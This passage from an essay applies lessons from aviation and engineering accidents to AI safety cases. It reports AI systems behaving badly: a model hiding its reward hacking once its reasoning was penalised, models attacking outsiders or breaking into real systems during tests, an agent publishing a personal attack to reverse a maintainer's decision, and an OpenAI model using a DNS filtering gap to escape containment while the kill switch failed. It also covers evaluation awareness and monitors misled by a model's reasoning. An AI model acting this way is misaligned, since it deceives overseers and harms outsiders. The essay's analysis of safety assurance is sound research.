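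Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence, as Google discovered by accident. In October 2026 it described a training run with a penalty for reward hacking, which means using a shortcut to get a high score instead of doing the task. The penalty was meant for the model's work, but the system that applied it could also see the model's written reasoning. A model can lower such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

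Over the run, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's writing. Judging by its reasoning alone, a reader would have concluded that it was cheating much less. But the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. Features of the solutions that usually accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. If shortcuts increased as much, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. The run was small and not part of any released model, so it shows that the effect is possible but doesn't establish its size in products. Google gave it as an example of why it does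 not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Reasoning can also mislead a monitor without any such penalty. When models in AISI's replays went ahead with an attack, they considered possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. In the other runs, a monitor checking for a knowing decision to do harm would have found none. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that its target was simulated, such as the date being 2026. In a separate incident during a test for Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have raised no alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. The same faulty reasoning would have caused the misconduct and kept the monitor from catching it, much as a false sensor reading on the 737 MAX both activated MCAS and set off the alarms that confused the pilots.

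Outside reviewers often see even less, because some developers show them only a summary of the model's reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning with the summaries and found that a reviewer who saw only the summaries would have missed about half the signs of evaluation awareness. Clear signs appeared in 5.1% of the full texts and 2.6% of the summaries, and weak signs appeared in 53% of the full texts and 29% of the summaries.

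Human review is hard to scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, after finding a fourth incident in which a Claude model had got into real systems during a test, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for others. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer reading. One person spending a minute on each would need roughly 80 working years, so Anthropic had Claude read them. Human oversight of a large system may therefore mean that a few people check what another model selects for them.

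Testers make assumptions of this kind too. AISI did not tell the models in its July test to leave outsiders alone. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as explaining that it had not been clear "that such instructions were necessary when using models with alignment training". The test showed that alignment training was not a sufficient safeguard.

A developer can check its monitor much more thoroughly than Boeing could check pilots. It can insert thousands of records of known misconduct, including some with innocent-sounding reasoning, and count how many the monitor catches. But the result may not last, because further training can change what a model reveals, as it did in Google's run. Pilots, in contrast, react about as fast after an aircraft's software update as before it. The developer therefore has to repeat the measurement for each version and use the measured rate in the safety case.

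The safety case also needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on what the model says about itself. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute's security team discovered the July misconduct when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's systems. Limits on what a model can reach and alarms on what it does still work when the model's reasoning is wrong or doesn't mention what it is doing.

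### Changes after the assessment

Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful a year before the MAX's certification, but the documented safety analysis covered only the weaker version. A frontier model can change more often, and the changes may come from people who have never seen its safety case. A customer may connect it to a company's email, rewrite its standing instructions, or fine-tune it on new examples, and the evidence then describes a different system from the one in use.

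AI safety cases are poorly prepared for changes to a system during deployment. Feakins and colleagues point out that the framework by Clymer and colleagues applies to a particular "deployment window". Renewing the case when that window ends would deal with planned changes, but not with a new tool that a customer adds halfway through.

A change of tools and permissions can give a model new ways to cause harm. When a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library rejected a contribution from an agent built on the OpenClaw framework, the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed. Anthropic (2026) calls the case a real-world warning sign. Tests of a model in a chat window would reveal little about this risk, because the model could write an insulting text there but not publish it.

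Some changes are accidental. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. One incident dated from January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. During those months, nobody knew that any argument that assumed sealed tests was wrong.

The conditions can even change within a single task. When a long task outgrows the amount of text a model can handle, the model writes a summary and continues from that. In AISI's July test, the summary described real people in words that suggested they were simulated, so the model carried its own mistake forward as background information. In the replays, Mythos 5 also became more likely to say, without evidence, that its target was simulated as the task went on. A test that stops after ten minutes provides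 no evidence about these later changes.

Boeing's engineers could have worked out most of the effects of a larger stabiliser movement, but AI developers can't do the same for a change in training, and their intuitions may be wrong. Researchers at Google DeepMind traced most of Gemini's safety-related properties to its initial training combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning. They had expected otherwise, and caution that the finding may not apply to other models or future versions of Gemini. If specialists inside the company can misjudge which stage matters, an impact analysis based on expert judgement is weak support for leaving a test out.

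It is much cheaper, though, to repeat a model's tests than an aircraft's. A developer can run thousands of automated tests on every new version and withdraw a bad one from its own service within hours. The safety case could therefore list the changes that suspend its conclusion and the evidence that would restore it:

| Change | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | The model can do things that were impossible in the tests | Misconduct tests with that tool; a check of what the model can actually reach |
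| New standing instructions | Caution may depend on the old wording | Tests of refusals and of resistance to jailbreaks |
| Fine-tuning | Any behaviour may change, including what the reasoning reveals | The full set of tests, and the monitor's detection rate |
| Longer tasks | The model works from its own summaries | Tests as long as the new tasks |

The Institute for Security and Technology proposes a similar approach, with staged deployment, live monitoring and "recurrent authorization", meaning permission to operate that lapses unless renewed. Neither approach works for a model whose weights are public, because the developer will not learn of most changes and cannot withdraw the model. The safety case for such a model has to cover the changes users could make. OpenAI tried to do this by retraining gpt-oss for the worst case before releasing it.

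### A precise number from thin data

Boeing's estimate of how often a 787 battery would vent was far too low, mainly because Boeing based it on the record of a different kind of cell. AISI's figures show how test results for models can lead to the same mistake.

GPT-5.5 attacked no outsiders in 500 runs. By the rule for a clean record, this gives 95% confidence that its attack rate in such scenarios is below 0.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable model from the same company, attacked in 7% of runs. According to the table of results, GPT-5.5 held back mostly because of practical obstacles, so its low rate reflects the difficulty of the attack more than the model's restraint. The 0.6% would be a poor basis for predicting what GPT-5.5 itself would do if the attack were easier.

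Opus 5.5 also had a clean record over 300 runs, which suggests a failure rate below 1%, but those were three runs of each of 100 scenarios. If the scenario largely determines what the model does, the record is equivalent to about 100 independent runs, and the limit rises to 3%. The published rate of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 comes from one failure in 300 runs, which gives an upper limit of 1.6% at 95% confidence. None of these limits accounts for runs in which the model behaved well because it suspected a test. Järviniemi and colleagues also caution that their results come from hacking exercises and may not apply elsewhere.

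Large numbers of records can be just as misleading. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth, then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more, which made the rate about one in 120 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500 although the models had not changed. Neither figure measures the risk, because in most of the added transcripts the model probably had no internet access and could not have caused such an incident.

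Developers rely on expert judgement where test data run out. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, gives its overall assessment of risk in words instead of a probability, and reports errors in training, monitoring and evaluation. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models. Avoiding a number is honest when nobody can justify one, but it makes the assessment harder to disprove. Two failures were enough to show that Boeing's figure was wrong, but it is hard to say how many incidents would disprove a claim that risk is "very low".

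Extra runs cost little, so AI developers have less excuse than Boeing for small samples. But repeating the same scenarios only makes the estimate for those scenarios more precise. New scenarios are more useful, preferably written by people who did not write the first set. When a developer publishes a rate, it should give the number of distinct scenarios and an upper limit on the rate, and show how that limit changes if the main assumptions fail. When it publishes only a judgement, it can say in advance what would prove the judgement wrong, such as a single confirmed case of sabotage in a given period.

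### What has no counterpart in the accidents

A frontier model's test results might depend on whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and more tests of the same kind do not solve this problem. All the physical tests in the accident reviews could also fail to predict behaviour in service, but not for this reason, since a battery cell does not stay cooler because an engineer is measuring it.

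Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a model behaves well everywhere and a 10% chance that it behaves well only when it recognises a test. If a model of the second kind recognises every test, it passes them all, just as a good model would, so even a million passes leave the probability at 10%. Passes lower that probability only if such a model would fail to recognise some of the tests. If it would miss one test in 100 and misbehave each time, 300 passes cut the probability to about 0.5%.

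The assessor may not be able to tell which tests those are, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that no earlier method could identify individual cases of recognition while keeping the model from talking about it, so its researchers trained a model to produce a marker when it recognises a test. The marker helps them check detection methods, but an ordinary model doesn't produce one. Retraining can make the problem worse, because a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes may improve either its behaviour or its recognition of tests, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

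Engineers also understood, at least in outline, how the batteries and hulls could fail, so they knew which conditions to make harsher in a test, and investigators could explain the failures afterwards. There is no accepted theory of how frontier models could fail. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) gives the "lack of established theory and practice" as a reason safety cases are harder for AI than for other industries.

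Researchers have parts of a theory of when models misbehave. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that simple statistical tools could separate tests from real use in the internal activity of all six models it examined, though that does not show how a model will act on the distinction. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, and so favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue. If so, the danger should grow when a task is hard and the only way to finish it is forbidden, and testers could make those conditions harsher. But the evidence is indirect, and AISI lacked the training records needed to check the explanation. A battery engineer could test a cell under the harshest credible conditions by heating it to 70°C. Assessors cannot yet identify the equivalent test for a model, so they have to try many different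 tests without knowing which conditions matter.

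## Which failures of review and organisation would recur?

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, thinks that safety cases themselves invite failure. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she limits the term to an argument for why a system is safe, so the author knows the conclusion before starting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises the failures she expects. Authors look for evidence that supports the conclusion and tend to ignore evidence against it (confirmation bias). They may also start after the design is finished, when it is too late to change it, or treat the safety case as required paperwork. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

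Leveson would prefer regulators to prescribe a rigorous process. In a mailing-list discussion that Daniels (2014) reproduces in *NYTimes*, she argued that a company following a required process does not choose which evidence to show, which prevents confirmation bias. She also doubted that the US government would pay for enough regulators able to judge free-form arguments. According to Leveson, some American companies promoting safety cases hoped to use them to avoid existing procedures and save money.

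Other engineers in the discussion disagreed. Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway in Asia, replied that developers select the evidence under any kind of regulation. Paperwork can prove that a review took place without showing whether it was any good. In another message in the *NYTimes* thread (2014), Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who check American aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf did not also suffer badly from confirmation bias. Ladkin's *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* adds that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems.

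The Boeing accidents support Chambers. Boeing certified the 787 battery and the 737 MAX under American rules that prescribe a process and do not require a safety case. Its engineers still assumed that one overheating cell would not make its neighbours overheat and that pilots would quickly counter MCAS. The MAX case also gives an awkward answer to Ladkin's question, because Boeing employees acting for the FAA were among those who let the MCAS assessment through. Confirmation bias therefore seems to be a problem for safety assessment in general. Leveson's remedy is not yet available for frontier models, because nobody knows which development process would make one safe.

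### Faulty reasoning in real safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for bad reasoning in three published safety cases. Two of them read each case separately, then agreed which of their objections were sound:

| Subject of the safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
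| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The total of 29 fallacies is exaggerated, because 15 were the same bad inference repeated. Reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. In one part of that case, four statements were meant to show that the design of the pilots' training was valid, but three were only claims that somebody had specified the training. The argument in the third case was that the whole airspace would be safe because each region was, but it left out handovers of aircraft between controllers.

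The reviewers often found different fallacies. In the third case, one found ten and the other eight, but only four were the same. If they searched independently and every fallacy was equally easy to find, that overlap suggests a total of about 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20, including six that neither found. Some fallacies are harder to spot, so the true number is probably higher. A second reviewer helps, but two may not be enough.

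Greenwell and colleagues assessed only the reasoning in the cases, and an argument can be flawless even if the system is unsafe, or flawed even if it is safe. Two of the cases were also preliminary, and neither reviewer needed expert knowledge of the subjects.

*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes a related problem, in which safety work reassures people without giving them grounds for confidence. Rae and Alexander find it in everyday practice as well as in accidents. The nail test of the 787 battery fits this description, because everyone who heard the result had more confidence in the battery, although a dangerous battery would also have passed under those conditions.

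### "Risk Cases" and defeaters

After the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the regulator and the armed services write them instead of contractors, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. These "Risk Cases" would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. He was also wary of the diagrams, some of them yards long, that many authors use to set out their arguments, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity".

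The new name, "Risk Case", would probably do little by itself. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* defines a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP levels", so the author still has to confirm something. The other changes matter more. In a short document, the project team could hardly have missed that 40% of the Nimrod's hazards were open, and an air engineer would have known when the duct was hot. But a "home-grown" case has a drawback for an AI developer, because the people who trained a model know most about it and may also be the most attached to it. Somebody else therefore has to challenge what they write.

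Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, makes challenges part of the safety argument. The lower claims must together guarantee the claim they support, and anyone who doubts a claim or a step attaches the doubt as a "defeater". Those making the argument must either refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Defeaters stay on file so that later reviewers can see which doubts have already been dealt with.

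A safety argument might claim that the reactor's temperature sensor will report every overheating. A defeater might be that the sensor's filter discards true readings if the temperature rises too fast. The engineers could refute this by showing that the reactor can never heat up that fast. If they can't, they have to change the filter or get someone to accept the risk.

Using the method also means judging how much each piece of evidence favours the claim over its opposite. Suppose an engineer gave even odds that thermal runaway could spread through the 787 battery. If the test was so mild that the battery would pass either way, a pass leaves the odds even. An author who made that judgement in 2006 would have had a reason to repeat the test on a hot, grounded battery. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a counter-case, which argues the opposite of the main claim. In the 2014 discussion,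 Matthew Squair similarly called for "pitiless non-advocate reviews" and said that a case arguing why the system is unsafe would inspire still more confidence (Squair 2014, *NYTimes*).

Hawkins spreads the search for challenges to a safety argument over the whole project. After adding each level of the argument, the people writing it look for challenges to that level before they go further. At that stage a claim is only a proposal, and they may find that they cannot support it.

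Neither approach finds a hazard that nobody thinks of. Accepting a remaining risk can also become a convenient way to avoid resolving a difficult defeater, as happened when the Nimrod's fire hazard was rated "Tolerable".

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nobody has good evidence on whether the money and effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, found very little serious research on the question. The main study relied on published literature and interviews, and reports of successful projects are "little more than detailed anecdotes". Most other safety activities also lack good evidence. Accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases private, and nobody can afford to build the same plant twice to compare two methods.

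Comparisons between industries or periods do not settle it either. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, points out that major accidents on North Sea oil platforms stopped after safety cases became compulsory, but regulators and companies could have made other changes in the same years. Leveson counters such arguments by saying that Britain's good record on workplace safety is at least a century older than safety cases, and that the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has an excellent record without them. The SUBSAFE comparison has the same weakness, because the Navy differs from an oil company in many other ways.

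Assurance 2.0 is newer, so there has been less time to test it. There are plausible reasons to expect safety cases to work but little recorded experience to confirm it, much as with the new systems they are supposed to justify. Habli and colleagues want researchers to study how safety cases change what engineers do, and to test rival explanations, including some unfavourable to the method.

### Presuming that the model is safe

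AI developers have more than once made the dangerous mistake of assuming that a model could not reach the real internet during training or tests. Anthropic's testers assumed this in the incidents where Claude got into real systems, and OpenAI assumed it in the safety case for a training run in September 2026.

There is also evidence that AI developers do not generally presume their systems are safe. OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and Anthropic disclosed errors in its training and monitoring. Feakins and colleagues fear that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", but they accept that researchers are not trying to write documents that merely confirm a conclusion, and they credit the researchers with rigorous tests.

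Developers can admit that a model is dangerous more easily than they can admit that its safeguards are inadequate, because only the second admission hinders a release. Anthropic came close to making the second admission in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general use. Ryan Greenblatt worries about tests that would go into a safety case if the result was good but would change nobody's actions if it was bad. Developers could address this worry by announcing before a test which results would delay the release.

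### Reviewers who depend on the author

The Nimrod's independent adviser approved work it had not read. Outside reviewers of frontier models seem to do better. METR examined the reasoning in Anthropic's pilot risk report, and another evaluator refused to give a verdict on a model's alignment.

But these reviewers see only what the developer shows them, and the developer makes the final decision. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back may also be reluctant to write a harsh report. The independence of the assessors who now work on site at OpenAI will depend on whether they can publish an unwelcome finding in full and whether OpenAI has to respond to it.

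Reviewers need skill as well as independence. Haddon-Cave cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who observed that a safety case needs one person able to write it and another able to challenge its assumptions, and that the second is too often missing. Leveson's doubt about regulators applies strongly to the European AI Office, whose small evaluation unit has to judge arguments about models that their own developers do not fully understand. Greenwell and colleagues found that two careful readers each missed much of what the other found, which is a reason to involve several organisations with different backgrounds.

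### Open issues at a deadline

BAE Systems handed over the Nimrod safety case with many hazards unresolved, and the project team recorded them as closed without resolving them. It is hard to tell whether AI developers do the same. They publish system cards and risk reports after deciding to release a model, so a doubt that someone dropped just before the decision would not appear. An inquiry that could demand documents revealed the Nimrod's open hazards, and a congressional investigation revealed Boeing's internal messages.

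The evaluator's refusal to give a verdict is an open issue that did become public. A safety case should show what the developer did about such a refusal, who accepted the remaining doubt, and for how long.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest judging the decision as well as the system, by asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed and whether the developer could reverse it. A company can release a model through its own service with a minor issue unresolved, because it can withdraw the model the next day if necessary. It can't withdraw published weights, so it should resolve the issue before releasing an open-weight model, even if that means missing the planned date.

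### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI recently had to decide how to treat a precursor. On 20 September 2026, one of its research models was working on a search task in training and was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot.

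OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, as Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports. But detection was of limited use because the automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the "kill switch" failed.

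OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until it had checked that the gap was closed and tested the system further. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says training resumed in offline environments on 1 October, after 11 days.

OpenAI responded much better than the organisations in the accident cases. It treated one escape as evidence about all its training runs and said which assumption had failed. The Nimrod's managers, by contrast, treated a burst duct as a one-off, and Boeing's engineers dealt with the charging faults behind two battery failures without reconsidering what a short circuit could do. OpenAI also made the pause depend on tests, whereas the FAA let the MAX fleet keep flying after the first crash while Boeing worked towards a deadline.

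The episode is still not a clear success. Forkast counts it as OpenAI's second such escape in three months. The first was presumably the break-in at Hugging Face that came to light in July, after which containment should have received more scrutiny in a safety case. Nobody outside OpenAI could have ordered or extended the pause, and outsiders can't easily judge whether 11 days allowed enough testing.

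In November, OpenAI said that a central system could now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and that its strongest models continually test the containment. The 35 seconds start with the order, so they exclude the time taken to detect a breach. If detection still took 15 minutes, as in September, a breach would last more than 15 minutes. A model that works much faster than a person can do a lot in that time, so a safety case should state the whole time from breach to halt, and OpenAI should measure it in unannounced drills.

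### AI as author and reviewer

Developers already use models to read more transcripts than people could, and could use models on safety cases too. Bloomfield and Rushby's tools include an assistant that helps to assemble arguments, and they expect language models to help greatly in translating claims into formal logic. They also want authors to update safety cases more often, which automation makes practical.

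Models are probably most useful for work that is tedious to do and easy to check. A model could mark every repetition of a bad inference, whereas Reviewer A gave up after a few. It could also check that each requirement has a test, which might have shown that one of the FAA's conditions for the 787 battery was not backed by a test of thermal runaway. A model can also suggest defeaters, since a person can quickly discard the silly ones.

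Judging whether an argument is good enough is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of the pairs, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score 50% on average, and 60% or more about 4% of the time. Since this was the best of several models, some of its lead over guessing may be luck.

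Asking many models would not necessarily help. If 25 reviewers were each right 60% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority would be right about 85% of the time. But 25 runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, as separately written versions of a program do. A model from the same developer may also share the faults of the model under review.

Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their system better, and that automation could remove this benefit. Joshua Clymer, who helped introduce safety cases to AI, also expects most of their value to come from clearer thinking by researchers. A developer that lets AI write its safety case could end up with a longer and more polished document that nobody in the company had needed to think through. Several of Haddon-Cave's complaints would then apply again.

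### When competitors don't wait

Some researchers expect even well-written safety cases to have little effect. Greenblatt thinks that if AI advances quickly, companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that justify high confidence, and unlikely to slow down voluntarily for lack of them. He expects safety cases to have a fairly small effect on companies' behaviour, especially at the less responsible companies. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, thinks the field pays too much attention to scenarios with enough political will for costly precautions.

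OpenAI's pause counts against the strongest version of this view, because the company stopped its most important work without a regulator's order. But the pause lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI could close the gap. A safety case that failed for a deeper reason, such as the lack of a reliable way to test a model's alignment, might require a pause of months or years while competitors continued. Nothing so far shows that a developer would accept such a pause, and OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to respond to dangerous releases by competitors.

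For this reason Greenblatt and Clymer prefer risk reports for now, in which developers describe the dangers they have found without having to argue that the model is safe. Risk reports remove much of the pressure towards confirmation bias and do not depend on anyone's willingness to stop. However, they give up the main strength of a safety case, that the developer must persuade someone before going ahead. Titan's sensors recorded the damage to its hull, but nobody outside the company could act on that data.
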